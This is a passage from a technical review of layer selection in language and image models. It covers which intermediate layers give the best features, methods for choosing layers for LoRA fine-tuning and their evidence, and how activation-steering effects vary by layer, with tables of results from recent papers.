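A weighted sum of layers performs poorly in both studies that tried it. It averages almost 7 points less than the best single layer in the table, and Batra and colleagues found that a similar mix scored 0.83 points below the last layer. A weighted sum could match any single layer by giving that layer all the weight, so these results suggest that the weights are hard to learn. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* also finds that naive ways of combining layers fail to recover the useful information.

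A learned combination of layers can also transfer badly to a new subject. Ulanovski and colleagues trained their method, Cayley-Encoder, to judge the similarity of general sentences, then tested it on other collections without further training. On BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, the best single layer beat Cayley-Encoder in all four models, by between 8 and 18 points on a 100-point scale. Cayley-Encoder did better on most of the other collections.

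Pooling also affects accuracy. Cayley-Encoder's accuracy at recognising emotions rose from 69.6 to 89.7 percent when Ulanovski and colleagues gave it every token's vector from every layer of Gemma-2-2B instead of averaging the tokens. In that task, averaging lost more useful information than any choice of layer could recover.

### Image models and unfamiliar data

Skean and colleagues tested five image models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and accuracy rose towards the last layer in all of them except AIM. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 image models on 18 datasets and found that the benefit of taking features from somewhere other than the last layer's residual stream depends on the images.

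Across the datasets, the average gain from using the best place in the network instead of the last layer rises with the last layer's error rate (a rank correlation of 0.87). For example, a DINOv2 model with 307 million parameters classifies 99.0 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly from its last layer, and using the best place adds only 0.1 percentage points. On Quickdraw, a collection of rough doodles, accuracy from the last layer is 59.6 percent, and using the best place adds 8.4 points.

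Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain at most one percentage point. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. For the same model, that share is about 10 percent on CIFAR-10, 21 percent on Quickdraw and 6 percent on RxRx1, a very hard set of cell images. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't predict how much an earlier layer or another place in the model will help.

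A more controlled test gives better evidence that unfamiliar data matters. Odonnat and colleagues trained classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on copies with blur, snow, noise or altered contrast. As the damage worsened, the possible gain grew and the best layer moved earlier. They also fine-tuned models on a new dataset. When the new images differed greatly from the original training data, the middle layers were best before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose steadily to the last layer.

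For image models, the best place to take features within a layer was usually inside the feed-forward network, just after its nonlinear step. Using these features from the last layer improved accuracy in 63.7 percent of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. It recovered 42 percent of the possible gain on average, compared with 32 percent for the best layer of the residual stream. These vectors generally have more entries than the residual stream, and the larger size alone may help a linear classifier.

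The results for AIMv2, AIM's successor, weaken the idea that autoregressive training makes the middle layers best. With the 307-million-parameter version, features from inside the last layer's feed-forward network matched the best result from any layer on 8 of the 18 datasets. The amount of training may also affect how much choosing the best place to take features helps. Doing so removed 15.7 percent of errors with ViT but only 7.6 percent with DINOv3, which was trained on the most data. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that more training caused the smaller gain.

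### Choosing a layer without labels

With labelled examples, testing frozen features from every layer takes little compute, because one pass through the model provides the activations at every layer and only the small classifiers need training. Methods that choose a layer without labels are mainly useful when there are no labels yet.

Early support for using entropy came from a 2024 paper by Skean and colleagues. In Llama 3 8B, they found a correlation of −0.43 between the entropy of intermediate layers and performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They found no such relationship in Mamba2 8B, but that model scored only 26.8 percent, where guessing gives 25 percent, so there was hardly any above-chance performance for entropy to predict. MMLU also measures the whole model's answers, not how well one layer's features work on a new task.

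The 2025 paper compares the measures with MTEB scores. DiME, curvature and InfoNCE correlate especially strongly with task scores in Pythia 410M. LiDAR and dataset entropy correlate most strongly in BERT. The paper uses distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether a measure rises or falls as task scores rise.

In Pythia, task scores correlate negatively with DiME and LiDAR and positively with the InfoNCE loss, which is further evidence against the noise-removal explanation. But these correlations come from a single 24-layer model in which neighbouring layers have similar values. Any measure that peaks or dips in the middle layers would correlate strongly with a score that does the same.

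In a 2025 conference talk, Skean advised people to test layers at 20 to 70 percent depth and to use prompt entropy to find the best ones in autoregressive transformers. A high correlation doesn't show how many points such a rule would gain. Batra and colleagues measured this for several rules, using 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset, pooling method and classifier:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Gain over last layer, in points | Choice among the three best layers |
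|---|---|---|
| Stable Geometry Index | +1.20 | 52% |
| Highest effective rank | +0.45 | 43% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 39% |
| Entropy | −0.29 | 40% |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.90 | 35% |
| Oracle layer | +3.00 | 100% |

Choosing the layer by entropy did slightly worse than always using the last layer. This doesn't directly refute Skean's advice, because the models in the table are encoders like BERT, which shows little compression in its middle layers.

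The Stable Geometry Index is Batra and colleagues' own method. It gives each layer a score

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

and picks the layer with the highest total. $C_\ell$ rewards a high effective rank. $R_\ell$ is higher when the strengths of the different directions depart from a simple power law. $S_\ell$ favours layers whose weakest directions aren't too faint and whose points have a high intrinsic dimension. $P_\ell$ adds a bonus based on relative depth $d$, proportional to $d^4(1-d)$ before rescaling, which is largest at 80 percent depth.

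The index recovers 40 percent of the oracle layer's gain without labels. Removing the depth bonus reduces the gain from 1.20 to 0.73 points, so a good part of it comes from a general preference for late-middle layers. Removing effective rank eliminates the gain. Batra and colleagues compared these variants on the same 383 combinations they used for the final result, which may make the chosen formula look better than it is.

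On the four small left-to-right models, the index gained only 0.11 points over the last layer, all of it on multiple-choice questions. It gained more in a separate test of four larger models, averaging 0.89 points for Qwen3.5-4B, 2.78 for XLM-RoBERTa-large, 4.96 for Mamba-2.8B and 5.11 for DeBERTa-v3-large. Each average covers only two or three datasets.

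## Which layers to fine-tune

Fine-tuning the wrong layers can damage skills the model already had. In an early study, *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee and colleagues tuned small groups of neighbouring layers in image models and found that the best group depended on how the new data differed from the old. For corrupted images, tuning only the first few layers worked best.

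Most people fine-tune language models by adding LoRA to every layer. Several groups now offer ways to pick a subset, but their scores often differ on which layers are important, partly because "important" can mean two different things.

### Necessity and plasticity

A layer can be important because the model already relies on it, or because fine-tuning changes it a lot. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, measure the two separately. The necessity of layer $\ell$ on task $t$ is the rise in loss when the residual stream bypasses that layer:

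$$N_\ell(t) = \mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus \ell}, t) - \mathcal{L}(M, t)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $M$ the full model and $M_{\setminus \ell}$ the model without layer $\ell$. Plasticity is the size of the update that fine-tuning writes into the layer:

$$P_\ell(t) = \|\Delta W_\ell\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (\Delta W_\ell)_{ij}^2}$$

With LoRA, $\Delta W_\ell$ comes from the product $BA$. Abbes and colleagues rank the layers by each quantity and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. If no two layers tie, this is

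$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_\ell d_\ell^2}{L(L^2-1)}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the difference between layer $\ell$'s two ranks and $L$ is the number of layers. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. If the layers of a four-layer model rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by necessity and 4, 3, 1, 2 by plasticity, $\rho$ is −0.8. Averaging $\rho$ over ten tasks, which include coding, mathematics and commonsense questions, gives a model's necessity–plasticity alignment.

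| Model | Alignment | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | not tested |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | not tested |
| Mamba-790M | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 |
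| RWKV6-3B | +0.54 | not given | +0.42 |

Alignment between how necessary a layer is and how plastic it is was negative in all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, averaging −0.39. In these models, the early layers tend to be the most necessary and the late ones the most plastic. For example, bypassing the first of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers does far more damage than bypassing any other, while the largest fine-tuning updates usually fall in the last eight.

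All four Mamba models had positive alignment, and so did RWKV, another recurrent design. Alignment was −0.02 for Falcon-Mamba-7B and +0.05 for Zamba2-2.7B, which mixes Mamba and attention blocks.

The two largest transformers scored close to zero, and the pattern may already be fading at 14 billion parameters, where Qwen3 scored only −0.06. Abbes and colleagues think that fine-tuning begins to change early layers as models grow. This fits Qwen3-32B, whose largest updates are near both ends of the stack, but fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because most of its largest updates are still in the last 16 layers.

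### How well the pattern holds up

LoRA itself might bias the results towards certain layers, so Abbes and colleagues repeated the measurement with full fine-tuning on 13 models. The sign of the alignment stayed the same in all 13. The layer rankings from LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost identical in Qwen3-0.6B (a correlation of 0.96) but much less similar in Qwen3-14B (0.39).

The pattern involves more than the first layer, since leaving that layer out moved the average for transformers up to 14 billion parameters from −0.39 to −0.35. This was worth testing because the first layer accounts for 62 percent of the total necessity in the average transformer and only 19 percent in the average Mamba model, so it could have produced the result by itself.

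Another control gave mixed results. Bypassing a layer removes all of it, whereas LoRA changes only some of its matrices, so Abbes and colleagues also measured both quantities on the same part of each layer. The result for Llama-3.1-8B stayed negative, at −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for the feed-forward network, but for Qwen3-8B the values were −0.07 and +0.15. They emphasise the Llama result, but the Qwen result suggests that the pattern depends partly on how one measures it.

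Their explanation for transformers is plausible. Removing an early layer changes the input to every layer after it, while an update to a late layer can alter the output without disturbing much else. They also prove a lower bound on the share of total necessity in the first half of the stack:

$$\text{share} \geq \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}$$

Roughly, $\kappa$ is how many times larger the first layer's contribution is than any later layer's, and $\beta$ limits how strongly a layer's output responds to small changes in its input. Even if $\beta$ is only 0.1, the first layer of a 32-layer model would have to contribute about 675 times as much as any other layer for the bound to guarantee that it makes half of the total contribution. We can therefore conclude very little about real models from the theorem.

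The explanation for Mamba is even weaker. Abbes and colleagues argue that the first layer has no special role because every Mamba layer reads the current token through its own gate. But the gate reads the residual stream, which transformer layers also read.

Zamba2 provides better evidence that the architecture matters, because both kinds of block in the model had the same training data. Its nine attention blocks make up 17 percent of the layers and receive 36 percent of the LoRA updates, but account for only 10 percent of the necessity. This comparison covers only one model with one mixture of blocks.

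### Forgetting an earlier task

Training on a second task can erase what a model learned from the first. Abbes and colleagues tested whether plasticity predicts how much it forgets. They found the six most plastic and the six least plastic layers on task A, and added LoRA to only one of these sets. They trained the set on task A and then trained the same layers on task B. The forgetting ratio is

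$$\text{FR} = \frac{\text{PPL}_A \text{ after task B}}{\text{PPL}_A \text{ before task B}}$$

PPL is perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. A ratio of 2 means that training on task B doubled the perplexity on task A.

In transformers, tuning the most plastic layers caused more forgetting than tuning the least plastic ones (p < 0.001, 66 pairs). State-space models showed no significant difference (p = 0.45, 54 pairs). Abbes and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning a transformer on successive tasks changes the same few late layers, so later tasks overwrite what earlier ones changed.

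The averages for individual models make the contrast look less sharp:

| Model | Most plastic layers | Least plastic layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 6.83 | 2.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.67 | 2.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.86 | 2.57 |
| Mamba-370M | 2.93 | 1.48 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.68 | 3.45 |

The effect is in the same direction in all five transformers, but it is several times larger in Qwen3-0.6B than in the others. Among the state-space models, Mamba-370M and Mamba-2.8B have sizeable differences in opposite directions, which cancel in the average. The choice of layer may still affect forgetting in a particular Mamba model, even if the effect can't be predicted from plasticity.

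A layer set can also get a low ratio by learning task A less well. Before task B, the transformers' perplexity on task A averaged 1.71 with the most plastic layers and 2.00 with the least plastic ones. Abbes and colleagues reasonably argue that this 17 percent gap is too small to explain a 39 percent gap in forgetting.

Still, anyone who needs the model to do task A will care about its final perplexity, not the ratio. Multiplying each model's average starting perplexity by its average ratio gives a rough estimate of it. Qwen3-8B ends at about 4.0 with the most plastic layers and 3.4 with the least plastic, so the less plastic layers are the better choice for that model. The figures are about 4.0 and 4.4 for Qwen3-4B, and about 5.1 and 5.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. In those two models, the more plastic layers may leave the model slightly better at task A even though they forget more.

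Abbes and colleagues recommend keeping adapters out of a transformer's early, highly necessary layers. This seems to conflict with their own test, in which fine-tuning the least plastic layers caused less forgetting. With negative alignment, many of those layers should be early ones.

Elastic weight consolidation tunes every layer but penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. It gave the least forgetting in both Mamba models tested, but in both transformers, tuning only the least plastic layers worked better.

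### Scoring layers before training

Measuring plasticity requires fine-tuning the model first, so it doesn't save a training run. Three other scores take less compute and need only the original model and some examples from the new task.

Ogawa, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning*, look for layers that change the representation most. They run the task's examples through the model and keep the last token's vector before and after each layer. They then compute how similar every pair of examples is before the layer (a matrix $K$) and after it (a matrix $Q$). Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two matrices:

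$$\text{CKA}(K,Q) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHQH)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(KHKH)\;\text{tr}(QHQH)}}, \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{p}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

Here $p$ is the number of examples, and $H$ subtracts the average. CKA is 1 if the layer preserves the pattern of similarities and close to 0 if it replaces that pattern entirely. Ogawa and colleagues score each layer as 1 − CKA and tune the highest-scoring half. In encoders like BERT they use the CLS token, whose starting vector is the same for every text. They exclude the first layer because this gives it a score near the maximum whatever it does.

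The second score uses gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Saket (2026), in *Aletheia*, runs five batches of training examples and adds up the length of each layer's gradient:

$$g_\ell = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \|\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\mathcal{L}(x_b)\|_2$$

where $\theta_\ell$ holds the layer's weights and $x_b$ is a batch. The method computes gradients for eight layers at a time to limit memory, and then adds LoRA to the top half. The probe takes less than 2 percent of the training time.

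The third method is Adaptive-LoRA, from Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*. They present it as an application of path patching, a technique that swaps activations between two runs of a model to trace which parts affect the output. But path patching only informs their analysis. The selection itself uses a simpler test, zero-ablation, on the original model:

$$I_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big[\,|q(x) - q_\ell^{A}(x)| + |q(x) - q_\ell^{M}(x)|\,\Big]$$

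For each prompt $x$ in a small set $D$, Adaptive-LoRA records the probability $q$ of the model's most likely next token. It then sets the attention output of layer $\ell$ to zero and records the token's new probability $q_\ell^A$, and does the same for the feed-forward network to get $q_\ell^M$. With 30 prompts and 28 layers, this requires 1,680 altered runs and takes under a minute on one graphics processor. Adaptive-LoRA usually tunes the top 30 percent of layers.

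| Score | Layers tuned | Accuracy compared with tuning all layers, in points | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 50% | Grade-school maths: +4.4 (LLaMA 2 7B), +3.3 (Mistral 7B), −0.5 (Gemma 7B) | LLaMA 2 7B trains 1.25 times as fast with about 15% less memory |
| Gradient norm | 50% | Grade-school maths: −1.7 to +3.5 across six models | 16–28% less training time; no memory figure |
| Zero-ablation | About 30% | Commonsense: +2.2 (Qwen2.5-1.5B), 0.0 (Qwen3-8B), −0.2 (Qwen3-32B) | About 3.5 times fewer adapter parameters; 1.08–1.13 times as fast if the first layer is included |

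The time saved depends heavily on the earliest layer in the chosen set, because training has to send gradients back from the output to the first layer that has an adapter. Ogawa and colleagues found that RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, trained only about 1.1 times as fast when the set included its first layers, but almost 1.4 times as fast without them.

Zuo and colleagues also found that choosing layers to fine-tune only from the second half of the stack made each training step 1.41 to 1.45 times as fast. Storing and reusing the output of the untouched lower half made three epochs of training about 1.7 times as fast on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, restricting the choice of layers raised perplexity by only 0.6 percent on code and 1.8 percent on general instructions.

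### Is tuning fewer layers really as good?

The accuracy gains in the table may partly come from differences in set-up, because Ogawa and colleagues took the scores for tuning all layers of the three 7B models from an earlier paper. Gemma did slightly worse on all four maths and coding tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, halving the number of tuned layers lowered DeBERTa's score by only 0.3 points but RoBERTa's by 2.5. About 60 percent of RoBERTa's drop came from a single test.

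Saket's benchmark results can't rule out real damage. The general-knowledge and maths tests used 200 questions each, so a model that gets half the answers right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than nearly all the reported differences. Both before and after training, Llama-3.1-70B scored 22.7 percent on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25 percent, so its unchanged score isn't evidence that the method preserves knowledge.

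The loss on held-out examples is more informative, and it favours tuning every layer. Saket gave the half-tuned models 25 percent more training steps, to use the time saved. Their loss was still higher than that of the fully tuned models in all three models tested: 0.368 against 0.311 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.354 against 0.309 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.716 against 0.648 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Zuo and colleagues report that fine-tuning 30 percent of the layers with Adaptive-LoRA can beat fine-tuning all of them on commonsense questions. But in their own test on Chinese instructions, perplexity was worse with the best 12 of 36 layers (12.32) than with all 36 (5.75). Both results can be true, because a model might fit the training text less closely and still answer multiple-choice questions better. Whether 30 percent of the layers is enough therefore depends on the test.

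The absolute scores also vary in ways that are hard to explain. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned in every layer at the same rank on 10,000 examples, Zuo and colleagues report an average accuracy of 66.9 percent in one place and 58.1 percent in another. This 8.8-point gap is several times larger than the gains they attribute to choosing layers, which in repeated runs averaged about 1.5 points for the 3B model but only about 0.2 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 10,000 examples.

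### Early layers or late ones

Zuo and colleagues find that the first 10 to 15 percent of layers consistently rank among the most important, while Abbes and colleagues find the largest updates near the end. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because zero-ablation measures how necessary a layer is rather than the size of its updates. Both groups agree that transformers rely heavily on their early layers.

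Zuo and colleagues argue that their score also identifies where adaptation happens. They ablated parts of models already tuned with LoRA, and the resulting layer ranking correlated with the original model's at 0.63 to 0.89. But ablating part of a tuned model removes what that part did before tuning as well as what LoRA changed. If the part's original contribution is much larger than LoRA's change, the two rankings will agree almost regardless of where LoRA had its effect.

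A better test of where adaptation happens is to record the output of one part of the model with the adapters switched off, then insert that output into the tuned model. This removes only the effect of tuning on that part. The test has been used to compare attention with feed-forward networks, and ranking whole layers the same way would help settle that question.

In transformers, the layers with the largest gradient norms tend to change least. Abbes and colleagues found that a ranking by gradient correlates at +0.47 with necessity and −0.66 with plasticity. Curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves, may explain this. For a single weight with gradient $g$ and curvature $h$, the lowest loss is about $g/h$ away. A weight with a gradient of 10 and a curvature of 100 needs to move only 0.1, while one with a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 2 needs to move 0.5. Early layers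 can therefore have steep gradients and still change very little.

None of this shows which layers are best to tune, because a large update isn't necessarily useful. Abbes and colleagues compared the most and least plastic layers in six transformers, using four different numbers of layers in each. The most plastic layers did better on the tasks' own measures, such as accuracy, in only about a quarter of the comparisons.

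Direct comparisons of early and late layers also disagree. In the Chinese-instruction test, tuning the first layers gave lower perplexity than tuning the last ones for every number of layers tested, from 4 to 32. In RoBERTa, tuning the last six layers scored about 1.2 points higher on GLUE than tuning the first six, and tuning the middle six scored higher than either.

The task probably accounts for some of this, much as Lee and colleagues found for images. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems, Qwen3-8B reached a perplexity of 1.13 with its six most plastic layers and 1.41 with its six least plastic. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, the most plastic layers did worse, with a perplexity of 9.80 compared with 4.46 for the least plastic. The most plastic layers were close to the output in both cases.

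Zuo and colleagues also report that the important layers depend on the task. They identified the seven most important of 24 layers for each of four datasets. On average, two datasets shared 39.5 percent of the layers that appeared in either set. All four sets included the first three layers, and half of the pairs shared no others.

Some of that variation is probably noise. Choosing layers for the same model with five different groups of 30 prompts produced sets that overlapped by only 65 percent.

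### Comparison with random and evenly spaced layers

Tuning any half of the layers saves time and memory, so a scoring method also has to beat a half chosen without one. Of the three methods, only Adaptive-LoRA comes with a test against random layers at the same budget. Zuo and colleagues measured perplexity on the Chinese instructions, where lower is better:

| Layers tuned, out of 36 | Adaptive-LoRA | First layers | Last layers | Random |
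|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.05 | 21.06 | 24.86 | 24.62 |
| 12 | 12.32 | 14.06 | 15.00 | 16.42 |
| 20 | 9.04 | 9.77 | 10.33 | 9.84 |
| 28 | 6.97 | 6.55 | 8.04 | 7.30 |
| 32 | 6.32 | 6.03 | 7.08 | 6.30 |
| 36 (all) | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

Adaptive-LoRA clearly beats randomly chosen layers when few layers are fine-tuned, but its advantage shrinks as more are added. Choosing the first layers, which requires no scoring, is a stronger baseline. It ties with Adaptive-LoRA at 4 layers and beats it at 28 and 32. The scores clearly helped at 12 to 20 layers, although Zuo and colleagues report no spread for the random sets, so it is hard to tell whether those sets were unusually poor. They did not test evenly spaced layers.

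Ogawa and colleagues tested evenly spaced layers but not random ones. On GLUE with RoBERTa, choosing layers by CKA beat using every second layer by 0.4 points and using the middle six by 0.2. On the three 7B models, CKA and the middle layers each won six of the 12 maths and coding comparisons with ordinary LoRA. CKA was ahead by about half a point on average, but without its 7.6-point lead for Mistral on HumanEval, the middle layers were slightly ahead.

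Ogawa and colleagues see that case as proof that their method avoids catastrophic choices. It could also be an unlucky result on a small coding test, where the middle layers' score varied by almost 3 points between runs.

Saket compares gradient selection only with tuning all layers. Liu and Litman (2025) come closest to a random baseline in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*. They trained models to recognise why a writer had revised a sentence, for example to make it clearer or more fluent. At each training step, their method recomputes the gradient norms, sorts the layers by norm, and splits them into a high and a low group so that the norms within each group are as similar as possible. It then updates only the high group.

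On revisions to school essays, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 50.2 with gradient selection, 33.5 with four random layers and 50.6 with all layers. On revisions to published articles, the scores were 49.2, 48.9 and 52.4, so gradient selection was hardly better than random selection. Because the number of layers also differed between the methods, even the large gap on school essays may come from tuning more layers rather than better ones.

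Liu and Litman also tried two other scores in place of the gradient score, within the same method. A similarity score resembling CKA gave the best F1 on the essays (52.4), and ranking layers by the size of their weights gave the best F1 on the articles (52.6). The gradient score did better on the articles by another measure that suits unbalanced classes.

Abbes and colleagues tested several scores by tuning the highest-ranked sixth of the layers and, separately, the lowest-ranked sixth. If a score is useful, the highest-ranked layers should usually do better. With Qwen3-8B, they did better on five of seven tasks when ranked by gradient norm, four by plasticity, three by necessity and four when ranked at random. With Llama-3.1-8B, they did better on four tasks when ranked at random, and no score improved on that. In a similar test on Qwen3-14B with ten tasks and two random seeds, the highest-ranked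 layers by plasticity did better on two tasks with one seed and four with the other, compared with five for the random ranking with both seeds.

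## What happens when the same steering is tried at every layer

The choice of layer has a clearer effect in steering than in fine-tuning, where ranking layers beforehand often works no better than picking them at random. In many models, a steering vector does little in the first layers, works best in the middle or a little later, and in later layers becomes weaker or starts to ruin the text. The best layer varies with the model and the behaviour, and some of this rise and fall can come from how researchers run the test.

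### How a sweep works

Panickssery and colleagues established the method with CAA on Llama 2. They tested a vector at each layer and then steered at the layer with the largest effect, according to Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). Their dessert example uses layer 13 of 32, at 41 percent depth. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extended the sweep to every layer of three Llama 2 models, with 32, 40 and 80 layers.

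Multiple-choice sweeps like these can't show whether steering has damaged the model's writing, because each answer is a single letter. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, ran a sweep on full written answers, trying to make models explain things by analogy. For each of several hundred concepts, such as how bar codes work, Xu paired a prompt asking for a technical explanation with one asking for an analogy. At every layer, Xu used the average difference between the activations on the two prompts' last tokens as the steering vector.

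Xu then added each vector at its own layer while the model answered 100 technical prompts. Another model scored every answer from 1 to 5 for its analogies ($A$), its fluency ($F$) and how well it addressed the question ($I$). The layer's score is the harmonic mean

$$H = \frac{3}{1/A + 1/F + 1/I}$$

The harmonic mean drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 3.7 but a harmonic mean of 2.1, so a layer can't rank highest just because steering there fills the text with analogies that make no sense.

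In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, steering at layer 18 of 42 scored highest. On 300 new prompts, steering there raised the score from 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors of the same length left it at about 3.22. Asking the model for an analogy instead raised the score to 4.54.

Xu repeated the sweep on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. The 14 models have 572 layers in total, so testing one steering strength at every layer takes 57,200 written answers.

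### Where the peak falls

The last column gives the layer at which Xu found that the instruction-tuned model's vector stops changing direction from one layer to the next:

| Model | Layers | Best layer, base | Best layer, instruction-tuned | Direction settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2 | 9 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 5 | 18 | 28 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
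| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 24 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 45 | 25 | 46 |

In the instruction-tuned models, the best layer is between 34 and 64 percent of the way through the network. A layer that works for a base model may not work for its tuned version. In Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, the best layer is 20 layers earlier after tuning.

Other researchers have steered two of these models towards different behaviours. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) chose a layer for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered personality traits at the layers that Chen and colleagues had found most effective in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Bajwa and Poesio steered blocks of five layers. Some of these studies count layers from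 0 and others from 1, so small differences in layer number mean little.

| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Qwen2.5-7B, 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining by analogy | 11 | 18 |
| Corrigibility, power-seeking, self-awareness | 13 | 18 |
| Evil and sycophantic personas | 16 | 20 |
| Hallucinating persona | 16 | 16 |
| Deception | 11–15 | not tested |
| Awareness of high stakes; sycophancy | 6–10 | not tested |

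For every behaviour tested in both models, the best layer is proportionally deeper in Qwen than in Llama. The chosen layers are at 34 to 50 percent of depth in Llama and 57 to 71 percent in Qwen, so a single rule for all models would fit one of these better than the other. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which trains models to detect vectors added to their activations, uses about 67 percent depth in all seven of its models. That is layer 19 in Qwen 2.5 7B, close to the choices in the table, but layer 21 in Llama 3 8B, which is later than any layer chosen for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

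Some behaviours are best steered at layers far from the middle. Heyman and Vandeputte list the layers that worked best in earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues on formatting instructions. In Gemma-2-9B, these range from layer 9 of 42 for writing a set number of bullet points to layer 39 for highlighting sections. Agrawal (2026) points out in *Sweep Less, Steer More* that because the best layer varies, researchers have to repeat the sweep for each new behaviour and model, usually at several strengths.

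In Xu's base Gemma models, scores were nearly flat across layers. The best were only 1.36 to 1.88, so layers 2, 5 and 0 in the table aren't real peaks. Xu concludes that the vector exists in these models but doesn't affect what they write.

The scores alone can't establish that. The base models scored about 1.2 out of 5 for addressing the question ($I$), which limits the harmonic mean to about 2.4 even if the analogies and fluency are perfect. Xu also measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. It stayed at or below 0.018 at every layer of the base Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.094 at the tuned model's best layer. This supports Xu's reading only weakly, because in the tuned Qwen-2.5-32B a divergence of 0.004 accompanied a score gain of 0.31.

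### Why early and late layers often work less well

A mean-difference vector can only capture a difference that the model has already computed. In CAA, the vector comes from the activation on the answer letter. Before the first layer, that activation is just the embedding of A or B and contains nothing about the question. If A and B each match the behaviour half the time, the differences cancel and their average is zero. Attention has to add information about the question to the activation before the average can represent anything like sycophancy. A poor result at an early layer may therefore mean that the vector is bad rather than that the layer is hard to steer.

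When a vector is added near the last layer, too little computation remains to turn it into sensible behaviour. After the last layer, only normalisation and the output matrix are left, so the vector raises the scores of much the same tokens at every position, whatever the text is about.

Xu's original analogy vector had a similar fault. At strength 2, the tuned Gemma model got stuck repeating "imagine", which appeared 37 to 40 times, up from at most 2. Part of the vector pointed directly towards "imagine" and related words in the output matrix. Removing that part, which was largest in late layers, reduced the count to between 3 and 6.

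*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 so that half of the network can still process the change. This is a sensible reason to choose a middle layer, but it doesn't show that layer 40 works better than layer 30 or 50.

If early layers haven't computed the concept and late layers can't use it, the best place might be just where the vector's direction settles. Xu argues for this, using the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers:

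$$c_\ell = \frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\|v_\ell\|\,\|v_{\ell+1}\|}$$

A value near 1 means that the direction hardly changes. In the late layers of Gemma and Llama it exceeds 0.95. In all 14 models in the table of results, the best layer comes 3 to 25 layers before the direction becomes stable. The gap is at least 6 layers in the instruction-tuned models and 21 in Qwen-2.5-32B. These results don't support Xu's description of the best layers as consistently near the point where the direction becomes stable. Steering can evidently be effective before that point, so using it to pick a layer would usually mean going too deep.

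### When the effect fades

A change to the activations can also disappear before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening each was. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations, then used the probes' weights as steering vectors.

Adding the happiness vector at a single layer didn't change the model's ratings. Probes on the following layers detected more happiness, but the increase disappeared within a few layers. When Bigelow and colleagues steered at layers 7 to 14 together, the increase lasted to the output.

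The paper describes this as self-repair, in which later layers correct the disturbance. That is possible, but probe readings can't confirm it, because representations drift between layers and the later probes may not pick up the original vector. Steering at eight layers also adds eight vectors, so some of the lasting effect may come from the larger total change to the activations.

In the same model, a mean-difference vector did work at a single layer, so the fading depends on the vector and isn't a general weakness of single-layer steering.

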